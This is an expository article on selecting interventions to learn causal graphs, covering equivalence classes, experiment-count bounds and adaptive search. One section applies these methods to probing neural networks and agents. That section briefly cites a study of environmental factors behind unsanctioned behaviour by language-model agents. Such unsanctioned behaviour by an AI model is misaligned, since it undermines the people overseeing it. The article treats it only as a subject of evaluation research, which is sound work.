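# Choosing interventions to discover causal structure and to probe AI systems

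## Why causal structure has to be learned by experiment

Causal discovery is the task of finding out which variables in a system influence which others. The system may be a cell, an economy or a computer program. An investigator who can only observe the system has to infer causes from patterns in the data. Sometimes the investigator can also intervene, by setting a variable regardless of its usual causes or by changing how its value is determined, and then see which other variables respond. Interventions require money, time or computing, so it matters which variable is changed first.

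The classical theory of experiments gives little help in choosing which experiments to run. Ronald Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) starts from a treatment and one or more outcomes, and randomises the treatment. *Interventions and Causal Inference* (Eberhardt and Scheines, 2007) points out that this presupposes someone has already sorted the variables into possible causes and possible effects. When any variable might cause any other, one experiment is often not enough, and Fisher's theory does not cover which sequence of experiments would be best.

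### Causal graphs and two kinds of intervention

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A structural causal model adds a mechanism for each variable $X_j$, written as an equation $X_j = f_j(\text{its direct causes}, N_j)$, where $N_j$ is noise independent of the noise in every other equation.

Take socioeconomic status ($S$), income ($I$) and health ($H$), a case that Eberhardt and Scheines use. Status affects income, and both affect health:

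$$S = N_S, \qquad I = f_I(S, N_I), \qquad H = f_H(S, I, N_H)$$

The graph has the arrows S→I, S→H and I→H, where S is status, I is income and H is health. The joint probability has one factor per variable: $P(S,I,H) = P(S)\,P(I \mid S)\,P(H \mid S,I)$. If richer people are healthier, we cannot tell from passive data on income and health alone how much of the difference income causes and how much arises because status raises both.

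Suppose an experimenter assigns incomes by lottery. This is a hard intervention whose target is income. The lottery replaces the whole equation for $I$, so the lottery's distribution replaces the factor $P(I \mid S)$. In the graph, the arrow S→I disappears, while S→H and I→H remain. Any remaining association between income and health must be an effect of income.

Nobody is going to run that lottery, because it would cost an enormous amount and leave some people with too little to live on. A cheaper experiment pays randomly chosen people an extra $10,000 a year, so their income becomes $f_I(S, N_I) + 10{,}000$. This is a soft intervention, which alters the mechanism but leaves the arrow from status in place. Income and status remain correlated, but the supplement is independent of status, so if the people who receive it become healthier, income affects health.

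Biologists have both kinds of intervention too. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) gives gene knockouts, which fully suppress a gene's expression, as an example of hard interventions, and knockdowns, which partly suppress it, as an example of soft ones. Other authors call hard interventions "surgical" or "structural" and soft ones "parametric".

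Hard interventions don't always reveal more than soft ones, because cutting the arrows into the target also hides them. Suppose A affects B, and both affect C. An experimenter who randomises C will find it independent of A and B, just as if neither had any influence on C. A soft intervention on C would keep those arrows visible, but it gives no protection against unmeasured common causes. Eberhardt and Scheines conclude that neither kind is stronger in general.

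### What passive data leave open

Suppose three variables X, Y and Z are all correlated, but the correlation between X and Z disappears among cases with the same value of Y (X and Z are "independent given Y"). The chain X→Y→Z would produce this pattern because X affects Z only through Y, so once Y is known, X gives no further information about Z. The reversed chain X←Y←Z would also produce it, as would the fork X←Y→Z, in which Y causes both X and Z.

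More data of the same sort will not help. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show why with nothing more than Bayes' law. To specify the chain X→Y→Z one needs the probabilities $P(X)$, $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Z \mid Y)$. The fork needs $P(Y)$, $P(X \mid Y)$ and $P(Z \mid Y)$. But

$$P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(X,Y) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y),$$

so whoever has the numbers for one graph can compute the numbers for the other, and the two fit every possible data set equally well. The same step applied to Y and Z turns the fork into the reversed chain.

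The remaining arrangement, X→Y←Z, is called a collider because two arrows meet at Y. Suppose a car fails to start (Y) if its battery is flat (X) or its tank is empty (Z). Across all cars, flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated. But among cars that fail to start, those with a full tank are much more likely to have a flat battery. X and Z are therefore independent overall but dependent given Y. Chains and forks show the reverse pattern, so passive data can reveal a collider.

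Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences in passive data, and a Markov equivalence class is the set of all graphs equivalent to a given one. Equivalence is easy to check because Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, which are variables with two direct causes that have no arrow between them.

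The classes can be huge. If every pair of variables has a link, no collider can be unshielded, so each of the $n!$ orderings of $n$ variables gives a different member of the class, which makes 3,628,800 graphs for ten variables. But when Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, generated random graphs on 50 variables, they found small classes at every density they tried, so an algorithm using passive data left few edges undirected. For a chain of 50 variables without colliders, the class had 50 members, and the same algorithm found the links but could not determine their directions.

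Causal direction can sometimes be learned without experiments. On those chains, a rival algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, did better because it assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, and under those conditions the shape of the noise reveals the causal direction. Kugler and colleagues had generated data that met both conditions. An investigator who cannot justify these assumptions for a real system can identify only the equivalence class without experiments.

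An intervention breaks the tie without any assumption about the shape of the noise. Davis, Bramley and Rehder (2020), in *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, give the simplest case: setting Y changes X under the fork X←Y→Z, but not under the chain X→Y→Z. Working through all three candidates shows which variables respond to each hard intervention:

| True graph | Experimenter sets X | Experimenter sets Y | Experimenter sets Z |
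|---|---|---|---|
| X→Y→Z | Y and Z respond | Z responds | nothing responds |
| X←Y←Z | nothing responds | X responds | X and Y respond |
| X←Y→Z | nothing responds | X and Z respond | nothing responds |

Setting Y gives a different result for each candidate graph, so one experiment identifies the true one. Setting X identifies it only if the true graph is X→Y→Z. If nothing responds, two candidates remain and the experimenter needs another experiment.

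### How one edge can settle others

Listing every member of a Markov equivalence class soon becomes impractical. Andersson, Madigan and Perlman (1997), in *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Acyclic Digraphs*, replace the list with a single graph, called the essential graph. An edge in it is directed if it points the same way in every member of the class. All other edges are undirected, and passive data cannot determine their direction.

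One of their examples has four variables, with a link between every pair except B and C. The data reveal the unshielded collider B→D←C. That leaves the edges A–B, A–C and A–D, which allow 2³ = 8 combinations of directions. Three of these contain a cycle, and two more contain a second unshielded collider, B→A←C, which would have shown up in the data. The three remaining graphs all contain A→D, although that arrow is not part of any unshielded collider. If the arrow were D→A instead, the edges A–B and A–C would both have to point to A to avoid the cycles A→B→D→A and A→C→D→A. But then B and C would collide at A, which the data have ruled out.

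Meek (1995), in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, turned this reasoning into four local rules. Each rule directs an edge because the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new unshielded collider. Meek proved that applying the rules repeatedly finds every arrow that follows from the evidence. Three of the rules are enough for observational data, and the fourth is needed when an experiment or other source provides further knowledge about directions.

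In the four-variable example, the directions of A–B and A–C are still unknown. If an experimenter sets B and this changes A, the arrow is B→A. The other edge must then be A→C, because C→A would create the forbidden collider. This settles the whole graph, even though the experiment did not directly test A–C. If A does not change, the arrow is A→B, and the direction of A–C remains unknown. An experiment on A would settle both edges whatever the outcome.

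The difference is larger in longer chains. In the chain of 50 variables, learning that the first edge points down the chain determines the direction of the other 48 edges, while learning that it points the other way determines none of them.

### The usual assumptions

These inferences rely on assumptions that most of the literature shares. One is that there are no hidden common causes, which is called causal sufficiency. If an unmeasured variable drives both Y and Z, the two will be correlated, and an algorithm will draw an edge between them although neither affects the other. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) illustrates this error. Another assumption is that the graph has no cycles. If cycles are possible, finding that X causes Y no longer rules out that Y causes X. For example, drinking lowers inhibition, and lowered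 inhibition leads to more drinking. Some methods do handle graphs with cycles, including the one in *SCOUT* (2026), which works from soft interventions.

The third assumption, faithfulness, is the most contentious. It requires every independence in the data to come from the shape of the graph rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Without it, real arrows can be missed. Suppose each additional unit of A directly raises C by 6 and also raises B by 2, while each additional unit of B lowers C by 3. The total effect of A on C is then 6 − 2 × 3 = 0. Passive data on A and C show no correlation, and even an experiment that sets A alone produces no change in C.

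The traditional defence is that exact cancellation has probability zero if one picks the effect strengths at random. Mazaheri and colleagues answer that cells and engineered systems do not get their parameters at random. Control systems exist to keep some quantity steady while others vary, so one should expect them to contain cancelling paths. That seems right, and it weakens the defence for the systems people most want to understand. With limited data, near-cancellation can also mislead. Mazaheri and colleagues propose more intervention, because C does move if an experimenter holds B fixed and then changes A. They prove that hard interventions can recover the full graph despite cancellations, provided the experimenter can set enough variables at once and each variable visibly affects every child it reaches by only one path.

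Making fewer assumptions generally requires more experiments. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) illustrate this with the chain X←Y←Z in *Experiment Selection for Causal Discovery*. If the investigator assumes faithfulness, no hidden common causes and no cycles, randomising X in one experiment and Y in another identifies the chain. If the investigator keeps faithfulness but allows for hidden common causes and cycles, their solution uses three experiments, each randomising two variables together.

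### Where an evaluator can intervene on an AI system

A neural network fits this framework unusually well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out the standard correspondence. The network's inputs come from outside the causal model, as the noise terms did above. The variables are the network's activations (the values its internal components compute) and its outputs, the equations are the functions that compute them, and the causal graph is the network's connections. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a small network with two hidden layers as its running example. The first layer computes its activations from the input, the second computes its activations only from those of the first, and the output depends only on the second, so the causal graph is a chain.

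Setting a neuron to zero is a hard intervention, while replacing the computation of a group of neurons with a simpler function of the same inputs is a soft one. The same input and intervention always produce the same result, since nothing inside the network is random.

An evaluator with full access to a network starts with a complete graph with no hidden variables, which no biologist has. The graph does not show which of its many connections matter for a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request. Reading the activations reveals correlations with the behaviour, but *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) argues that one has to change a component and observe the output to find out whether it contributes to the behaviour.

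Internal activations are the first place to intervene, for instance by replacing an activation with one from a run on a different input (activation patching). Outside evaluators often lack access to the model's internals, but they can still change the input by rewording a prompt or removing one fact from it.

When the system is an agent that acts over many steps, evaluators can also change its environment. *Propensity Inference* (2026), for example, measures how twelve environmental factors affect unsanctioned behaviour by language models. Changing the environment differs from changing an input. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), from DeepMind, models an agent and its surroundings as a loop over time, in which each action alters the world and the world supplies the next observation. If an evaluator writes an observation by hand, that fixes what the agent receives at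 that step, which is a hard intervention on the input. Changing the environment is a soft intervention on the agent's inputs, because it alters the process that generates all the later observations but those still depend on what the agent does.

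## How many experiments are needed when all are chosen in advance

An experimenter sometimes has to choose every experiment before seeing any results, for instance because all the samples go to the laboratory in one batch. This is called a non-adaptive design. Because the true causal graph is unknown, the design has to work for any graph, so theorists ask how many experiments are enough in the worst case.

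The answers below assume faithfulness, no hidden common causes and no cycles, except in the part that drops these assumptions. They also assume that every experiment yields enough data to detect each independence without error, so sample size does not affect the number of experiments.

### What one experiment shows about a pair

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, derive their bounds by looking at the variables two at a time. What an experiment shows about X and Y depends on which of them the experimenter randomises:

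| Experimenter randomises | Kind of test | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| X but not Y | directional | X→Y if the two stay dependent whatever other variables one conditions on; otherwise Y→X or no arrow |
| neither | adjacency | whether there is an arrow, but usually not its direction |
| both | none | nothing, because randomising both cuts an arrow in either direction |

A directional test may not settle the pair. If the experimenter randomises X and finds no dependence, Y may cause X or there may be no arrow between them. Either an adjacency test in another experiment or the opposite directional test, in which the experimenter randomises Y and leaves X alone, would resolve this. To guarantee an answer, every pair needs a directional test plus one of these two.

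Randomising $K$ of $N$ variables gives $K(N-K)$ pairs a directional test. This number is highest when the experimenter randomises half of the variables. For example, eight variables form 28 pairs. Randomising one variable gives 7 pairs a directional test and the other 21 an adjacency test. Randomising four gives 16 pairs a directional test and 6 an adjacency test, but provides no information about the remaining 6.

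### One target at a time

When each experiment randomises one variable, $N-1$ experiments are enough for $N \geq 3$ variables. The experimenter randomises every variable except one, so every pair contains at least one target and gets a directional test. If both variables in a pair are targets, the pair gets a directional test each way. If one is the omitted variable, any experiment on a third variable provides the adjacency test.

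With $N-2$ experiments, the experimenter would never randomise two of the variables, A and B. If A causes B and both cause all the other variables, reversing the arrow between A and B changes none of the results.

Holding the other variables constant would take far more experiments than randomising. *N-1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, an earlier report by the same three authors, considers an experimenter who tests each pair of variables while holding all the others constant, and repeats the test for every combination of the others' values. Ten genes with three expression levels each form 45 pairs, and for each pair the other eight genes have $3^8 = 6{,}561$ possible settings, so the worst case takes 295,245 experiments, compared with nine if the experimenter randomises one gene at a time. These counts somewhat overstate the advantage of randomisation,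 because a randomised experiment needs enough samples to cover many of those settings.

### Eight variables in four experiments

Experiments with several targets reduce the number much further. Number eight variables in binary from 000 to 111, and in experiment $j$ randomise every variable whose $j$th digit is 1:

| Experiment | Targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
| 2 | 010, 011, 110, 111 |
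| 3 | 001, 011, 101, 111 |
| 4 | none (passive measurement) |

Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, and the experiment for that digit targets exactly one of the two variables. Three experiments therefore give all 28 pairs a directional test.

The three experiments don't settle every pair, because 111 is a target in all of them. For the pair 111 and 011, experiment 1 is a directional test with 111 as the target, but experiments 2 and 3 target both variables. If experiment 1 shows no dependence, the experimenter cannot tell whether 011 causes 111 or there is no arrow between them. The passive experiment resolves this by giving every pair an adjacency test. The total is then four experiments, compared with seven single-target experiments.

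Three experiments are enough for seven variables if the experimenter leaves out the number 111. Every remaining number contains a zero, so if all the 1s of one number in a pair are also 1s of the other, as with 010 and 110, some experiment leaves both variables untouched and serves as the adjacency test. Otherwise the pair gets opposite directional tests. The general formula for the number of experiments is $\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$, where the brackets mean rounding down. *Almost Optimal Intervention Sets for Causal Discovery* (Eberhardt, 2008) points out that the passive run makes a difference only when $N$ is a power of 2. An experimenter who already has passive data can skip that run.

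No design can guarantee success with fewer. Across $m$ experiments, a variable can have only $2^m$ different patterns of being a target or not. If $N$ is larger than that, two variables share a pattern, so every experiment randomises both or neither, and none provides a directional test between them. For 1,000 variables the formula gives 10 experiments instead of 999, but each of the ten randomises about 500 variables at once.

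Mathematicians call a collection of target sets a separating system if, for every pair of variables, at least one set contains exactly one of the two. Alfréd Rényi described the binary numbering in 1961, according to Hyttinen and colleagues, who brought many such results from combinatorics into causal discovery.

### Why complete graphs are the worst case

In a complete graph, which has an arrow between every pair of variables, passive data reveal no directions. Of Meek's rules for inferring one arrow from others, only the ban on cycles applies. An unlucky experimenter may also choose targets that are each an effect of all the variables not yet randomised. Randomising such a target cuts the arrows into it from those variables, and every directional test on it comes back negative.

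Missing arrows make the task easier. Eberhardt conjectured that once passive data have revealed the equivalence class, the number of experiments needed in the worst case depends only on the size of its largest clique, a group of variables in which every pair has an undirected edge. If that clique has $c$ members, $\log_2 c$ experiments (rounded up) are enough. Hu, Li and Vetta (2014) report in *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery* that Hauser and Bühlmann later proved this.

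The method is to colour the variables so that no undirected edge joins two of the same colour, then number the colours in binary and choose targets by digit as before. Variables of the same colour are targeted in the same experiments, but there is no edge between them to direct. The chain of 50 variables from the previous section needs two colours, so a single experiment that randomises every second variable directs all 49 edges. A complete graph on 50 variables needs 50 colours and therefore six experiments.

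Kocaoglu, Dimakis and Vishwanath (2017) proved in *Cost-Optimal Learning of Causal Graphs* that a design must test every edge if it has to work for every graph in the class. The direction of an untested edge can't always be inferred from the other edges, because its two variables might come before all the other variables in the causal order, and then the other arrows carry no information about it.

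### At most k targets per experiment

Few laboratories can randomise 500 genes at once. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines therefore also considered a limit of $k$ targets, with $k$ below $N/2$. They divide the variables into $N/k$ blocks and randomise one whole block at a time, leaving out the last. These $N/k - 1$ experiments separate all pairs in different blocks and give every pair an adjacency test. Within a block, binary numbering takes $\log_2 k$ experiments. Each of these randomises only half of the block, so the experimenter can treat two blocks at once. The total is

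$$\left(\frac{N}{k} - 1\right) + \frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k.$$

Fewer experiments can be enough even in the worst case, contrary to their claim that this many are necessary. For 100 variables and at most 10 targets per experiment, the formula gives about 26, but 18 are enough. The variables can be numbered from 00 to 99. For each of the two digit positions and each digit from 1 to 9, one experiment randomises the ten variables with that digit in that position. Any two numbers differ in some position, and at least one of them has a nonzero digit there. The experiment for that digit and position separates the two variables by randomising only one of them. Many of the other experiments randomise neither variable and so provide the adjacency test. *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2015) gives a general construction of this kind.

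Seventeen experiments would be too few, by a counting argument that Hyttinen and colleagues use. No two variables may be randomised in exactly the same experiments, so at most one variable can go unrandomised, and at most 17 can be randomised just once. The other 82 must be randomised at least twice. That requires at least 181 randomisations, but 17 experiments that randomise ten variables each allow only 170.

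### When there may be hidden causes or cycles

The designs so far rely on adjacency tests, which hidden common causes make unreliable, and on the assumption that there are no causal cycles. Without these, the experimenter has to test both directions, randomising X but not Y in one experiment and Y but not X in another.

A design that does this for every pair is a completely separating system. If all effects are linear, such a design is necessary and sufficient, even without faithfulness, as Hyttinen and colleagues note. Linearity helps because each experiment yields linear equations for the direct effects, and the investigator can solve the equations from all the experiments together.

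The binary numbering is not completely separating, since every experiment that randomises 011 also randomises 111. A design is completely separating if, when each variable is given a list of the experiments that target it, no variable's list contains another's. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that the largest such collection consists of all lists whose length is half the number of experiments, rounded down. Four experiments provide only six lists of two and five provide ten, so eight variables need five experiments. One variable is a target in experiments 1 and 2, another in 1 and 3, and so on. For 100 variables the number rises from seven with binary numbering to nine, which seems a small increase for dropping such strong assumptions.

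Many more experiments can be needed when effects are not assumed to be linear. In *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, Xu and Zhang (2025) allow both hidden causes and cycles and make no assumption about the form of the effects. They prove that, in the worst case, finding all direct causes of a variable requires an experiment that randomises all of those causes but not the variable itself. One experiment cannot do this for two variables if one directly causes the other. Eight variables can therefore require at least eight experiments, the largest of which randomises seven variables.

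### Choosing targets at random

Worst-case bounds are calculated as if an opponent had picked the true graph after reading the list of experiments. Eberhardt's *Causal Discovery as a Game* (2010) models this as a game in which Nature hides the graph for as long as possible and a scientist tries to find it at the lowest cost. Choosing experiments unpredictably can help the scientist.

Hu and colleagues show how much they help in a complete graph for which passive data are already available. The experimenter tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether to randomise it. In the true causal order, the variables then form alternating runs of targets and non-targets. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are both targets and a non-target $w$ lies between them. The experiment reveals $u$→$w$ and $w$→$v$, so the remaining arrow must be $u$→$v$, because $v$→$u$ would create a cycle. Only the arrows between variables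 in the same run remain undetermined.

The longest run usually has about $\log_2 N$ variables, and binary numbering can separate all the runs at once in about $\log_2 \log_2 N$ further experiments. With a million variables, the longest run would have about 20 members, and roughly six experiments would be enough instead of 20. This design is technically adaptive, because the experimenter has to see the first result to know where the runs are. When each experiment intervenes on only one variable, random choice helps much less, and the expected number of experiments still grows in proportion to $N$.

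The graph of a real system need not be the worst case. For graphs generated at random, Hu and colleagues prove that the expected number of experiments needed stays constant however many variables there are. In their simulations, one or two were typically enough for 15,000 variables, because the many missing edges allow the experimenter to infer most directions. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* (2025) studies experiments that each intervene on one randomly chosen variable, under assumptions that allow for hidden causes. The expected share of arrows with the wrong direction falls towards zero as dense random graphs grow, but the proven upper bound on that share does not shrink for sparse ones. An experimenter can rely on these averages only if the system's graph resembles the random graphs studied.

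### When some targets cost more than others

The number of experiments is a poor measure of cost if most of the cost comes from the targets, the variables intervened on. Kocaoglu and colleagues note that forcing people to smoke would be extremely costly, and they give cancer an infinite cost because no experimenter can assign it. The cost of a design is the sum of the costs of all targets in all experiments.

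The binary design does badly by this measure. For eight variables it takes 12 randomisations, four in each of three experiments, while single-target experiments take seven. Kocaoglu and colleagues found the cheapest design for an unlimited number of experiments. It leaves out the most expensive set of variables with no undirected edges between them and randomises every other variable exactly once. In a complete graph such a set contains one variable, so it is optimal to randomise each variable separately, except the most expensive.

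When the number of experiments is limited, some variables must be targeted repeatedly, and these should be the cheapest ones. Suppose eight variables form a complete graph and cost 1, 2, …, 8 each time they are targeted, passive data are available, and there is time for three experiments. The number of 1s in a variable's label is the number of experiments that target it. The total cost is 39 if the most expensive variable gets 000, the next three get labels with one 1, the next three get labels with two 1s, and the cheapest gets 111. Assigning the labels in the reverse order would cost 69. Seven single-target experiments, one for each variable except the most expensive, would cost 28.

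In general, finding the cheapest design under such a limit is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Experimental Design for Cost-Aware Learning of Causal Graphs* (Lindgren, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2018) proved this even for equal costs. It also analysed a greedy method that repeatedly gives the cheapest unused label to the most expensive set of variables with no edges among them. The method's total cost is at most slightly more than twice the optimum, provided the limit is several experiments above the minimum. In simulations with a limit of five experiments, its cost was close to the optimum.

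They also simulated graphs of 10,000 variables with at most ten targets per experiment, using a related method that trades off the number of experiments against the cost of targets. Increasing the number of experiments by 10%, from 510 to 561, lowered the total cost of the targets by 22%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the fixed cost of running each experiment.

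## Choosing each experiment from the results so far

In an adaptive design, the experimenter sees each result before planning the next experiment and can skip tests that earlier results made unnecessary. The methods below start from a known essential graph. As before, they assume that results are error-free and, until the last part of this section, that there are no hidden common causes or cycles. Each experiment has a single target unless stated otherwise.

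The chain of 50 variables shows how many experiments an adaptive design can avoid. Its essential graph is an undirected path, so any of the 50 variables could be the root, the variable from which all the arrows point away. Suppose the experimenter sets variable 25. If both of its neighbours respond, variable 25 is the root. If only variable 26 responds, then 24 causes 25, and the root is among the first 24 variables. If only variable 24 responds, the root is among the last 25. The experimenter then sets the middle variable of the remaining stretch, and so on.

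Five experiments always find the root. A non-adaptive design that targets one variable per experiment needs 25 for the same path, because every edge must have a target on at least one end. In general, the adaptive search takes about $\log_2 n$ experiments on a path of $n$ variables.

### Greedy rules

Most essential graphs have no obvious middle. With a greedy rule, the experimenter scores every possible target by how much the next experiment would reveal and picks the best one, without planning further ahead. In *Active Learning of Causal Networks with Intervention Experiments and Optimal Designs*, He and Geng (2008) score a target by how its possible results would divide the equivalence class.

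Their main example has five variables. V1, V2 and V3 all have links to each other, and V4 has links to V2, V3 and V5. Twelve causal graphs fit the passive data:

| Target | Graphs left after each possible result | Largest number left | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 8, 2, 1 or 1 | 8 | 0.98 |
| V2 or V3 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 or 1 | 3 | 1.70 |
| V4 | 6, 2, 2, 1 or 1 | 6 | 1.35 |
| V5 | 10 or 2 | 10 | 0.45 |

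The minimax rule is to pick the target whose worst result leaves the fewest graphs. The entropy rule is to pick the target with the highest value of

$$H = -\sum_i \frac{l_i}{L} \log \frac{l_i}{L},$$

where $L$ is the number of graphs in the class and $l_i$ is the number left after result $i$. Entropy is high when there are many possible results and they divide the graphs evenly. The formula treats all graphs in the class as equally likely. Both rules favour V2 or V3 here.

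The rules can also lead to different choices. Suppose ten graphs remain, and one experiment would split them into seven single graphs and a group of three, while another would split them into five pairs. The minimax rule selects the second experiment, because it would always leave two graphs, while the first could leave three. The entropy rule selects the first, which would identify the true graph in seven cases out of ten.

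He and Geng simulated 1,000 searches for one of the twelve graphs. One or two experiments were always enough with either rule, but 257 of the searches with random targets took three or four. The smallest batch that works for all twelve graphs has three targets.

Counting graphs becomes impractical when undirected edges join large groups of variables, although a random sample of the graphs can give approximate counts. These groups, called undirected components, can be handled separately because directing the edges in one never affects another. Components are often small. He and Geng found no component with more than 35 variables in several standard test networks, some of which had more than 1,000 variables. The largest components were all trees, which have no loops of edges. A tree, like a path, has one possible graph per variable. If the experimenter always sets a variable that splits the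 remaining tree into parts no more than half its size, five experiments are enough for 35 variables.

Another way to score a target is to count the edges that would remain undirected after intervening on it. Hauser and Bühlmann (2013), in *Two Optimal Strategies for Active Learning of Causal Models From Interventional Data*, pick the target that leaves the fewest in the worst case. They avoid listing every graph by checking only which neighbours could be causes of the target. Two neighbours can both be causes only if they are linked, because otherwise they would form an unshielded collider with the target.

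The greedy rule can take more experiments than necessary. In one of their examples, two experiments are always enough if the experimenter starts with variable 3 and then sets 2 or 5, depending on the result. The greedy rule starts with variable 5, because that leaves fewer undirected edges, and can then need three.

Their second method allows any number of targets per experiment and halves the largest clique each time. In the worst case, it needs as many experiments as the non-adaptive colouring method, so using earlier results doesn't improve the worst case when the number of targets is unlimited. Using earlier results greatly reduces the number of experiments when each can have only a few targets.

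Hauser and Bühlmann compared the methods on 4,000 random graphs with 10 to 40 variables. Their single-target rule beat random choice, but most of the improvement came from never choosing a variable whose edges all had known directions. Picking the variable with the most neighbours, a shortcut He and Geng suggested, did about as well as the full calculation. The multi-target method needed the fewest experiments, but it intervened on slightly more variables in total than choosing at random among variables that still had an edge of unknown direction.

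*From Observation to Orientation* (Elrefaey and Pan, 2025) selects targets adaptively using integer programming, a method for optimising yes-or-no choices. In simulations, it recovered the full graph with fewer interventions than random baselines. Those baselines are fairly easy to beat, since even a crude rule does much better than random choice.

### Checking a claimed graph

None of these results shows how close a greedy search comes to the best possible one. To measure this, *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) separates two problems. In search, the experimenter has only the essential graph and must find the true graph. In verification, the experimenter must check an expert's claim that a particular graph in the equivalence class is the true one.

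Verification can be much easier. On the path of 50 variables, an experimenter can check a claimed root in one experiment by setting that variable. The claim is correct if and only if all the variable's neighbours respond.

For other graphs, the number of experiments depends on the covered edges. An arrow $u \to v$ is a covered edge if $u$ and $v$ have the same direct causes, apart from $u$ itself. Reversing a covered edge gives another graph in the same equivalence class. An experiment that targets both ends of the edge, or neither, gives the same results for the two graphs. To check the claimed graph, the experimenter therefore needs, for each covered edge, at least one experiment that targets exactly one of its ends. Choo and colleagues prove that such experiments are also sufficient, because Meek's rules then direct all the other edges.

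Take a claimed graph in which A, B, C and D come in that causal order and every earlier variable directly causes every later one. The covered edges are A→B, B→C and C→D. The arrow A→C is not covered, because B is a direct cause of C but not of A. Setting B and C is enough to check the claim:

- When the experimenter sets B, C and D respond but A does not, which gives A→B, B→C and B→D.
- When the experimenter sets C, D responds but A and B do not, which gives A→C and C→D.
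- A and D are the only pair left. The arrow must be A→D, because D→A would create the cycle A→B→D→A.

B and C together touch all three covered edges. A set of variables that touches every edge in a given set is called a vertex cover. When each experiment targets one variable, the smallest set of experiments that verifies a graph targets a minimum vertex cover of its covered edges. The size of that cover is the graph's verification number, which is 1 for any path because all its covered edges touch the root.

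Finding a minimum vertex cover is hard for graphs in general but easy for covered edges. Suppose two covered edges $u \to w$ and $v \to w$ pointed to the same variable. Then $v$ would have to be a direct cause of $u$, and $u$ of $v$, which would make a cycle. Each variable therefore has at most one covered edge pointing to it, so the covered edges form separate trees, and a fast algorithm can find a minimum vertex cover of each tree.

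The same approach works when targets have different costs. If one hub variable causes all the others and there are no other links, setting the hub is enough to verify the graph. But if the hub costs more than all the other variables together, setting every other variable instead is cheaper. When each experiment can set up to $k$ variables, the number of experiments needed falls to about the verification number divided by $k$, and is at most one more than that figure rounded up.

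The verification number can differ between graphs in the same equivalence class. Choo and colleagues give an example with eight variables, in which three triangles share one variable that is also linked to the eighth. Some graphs in the class need three experiments and others need four. An experimenter therefore can't calculate the true graph's verification number from the essential graph alone.

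### Searching with clique separators

The verification number still gives a lower limit for search. When a search ends, its experiments have ruled out every other graph in the class, so they would also have been enough to verify the true graph. Choo and colleagues designed a search algorithm that provably stays within a certain factor of this limit. It extends the idea of testing the middle of a path:

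1. In each undirected component, find a clique whose removal leaves no connected part with more than half of the component's variables. This is called a clique separator.
2. Set each variable in the clique in a separate experiment. This directs every edge that touches the clique.
3. Apply Meek's rules to direct any other edges that follow.
4. Repeat with the components that remain, until no undirected edges are left.

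Step 1 is always possible because, in an undirected component of an essential graph, any loop of four or more edges has a shortcut edge between two of its variables. John Gilbert, Donald Rose and Anders Edenbrandt proved in 1984 that every graph with this property has such a separator.

In He and Geng's five-variable example, V2 and V3 form a clique separator. Removing them leaves V1 alone and V4 joined to V5. After the experimenter sets V2 and V3, only the edge V4–V5 may still be undirected. If V2 or V3 causes V4, the direction must be V4→V5, since the opposite arrow would create an unshielded collider. This happens in eight of the twelve possible graphs. In the other four, the experimenter needs a third experiment.

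The components at least halve in size each round, so about $\log_2 n$ rounds are enough for $n$ variables. The number of experiments per round is also limited, because a component whose largest clique has $c$ variables has a separator of at most $c-1$. Verifying the true graph takes at least $c/2$ experiments (rounded down) for that component alone, so each round uses at most twice the verification number. The whole search therefore takes at most on the order of $\log n$ times the verification number. With up to $k$ targets per experiment, the guarantee has an extra factor of order $\log k$.

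No algorithm can have a better guarantee for all graphs, because none can do better on a path. Whichever variable the experimenter sets, the root may be in the longer of the two remaining stretches, so no experiment is guaranteed to eliminate more than about half of the candidates. Search therefore takes on the order of $\log n$ experiments, while verification takes only one.

The gap is much smaller for other graphs. In a complete graph on ten variables, verification takes five experiments and search takes nine in the worst case. In simulations, Choo and colleagues' algorithm used about as many experiments as the best earlier methods and sometimes ran about ten times faster.

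The guarantee covers an experimenter who wants the whole graph. Someone who needs the directions of only a few edges may not do any better, as Choo and Shiragur (2023) show in *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs*. They construct graphs in which a single experiment would verify all the edges of interest, yet any search, even an adaptive or randomized one, may have to set a full vertex cover of those edges. Setting a vertex cover is always enough to direct those edges, so an adaptive search may do no better than testing them all directly.

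Adaptive search has a better guarantee when the edges of interest are all the edges within some group of variables. It can then direct them with at most order $\log m$ times as many experiments as the verification number of the whole graph, where $m$ is the number of variables in the group.

### When only a few rounds are possible

A laboratory may be able to run many experiments at once but have time for only two or three rounds. Choo and Shiragur (2023), in *Adaptivity Complexity for Causal Graph Discovery*, study how many experiments are needed when the experimenter has $r$ rounds and sees results only at the end of each.

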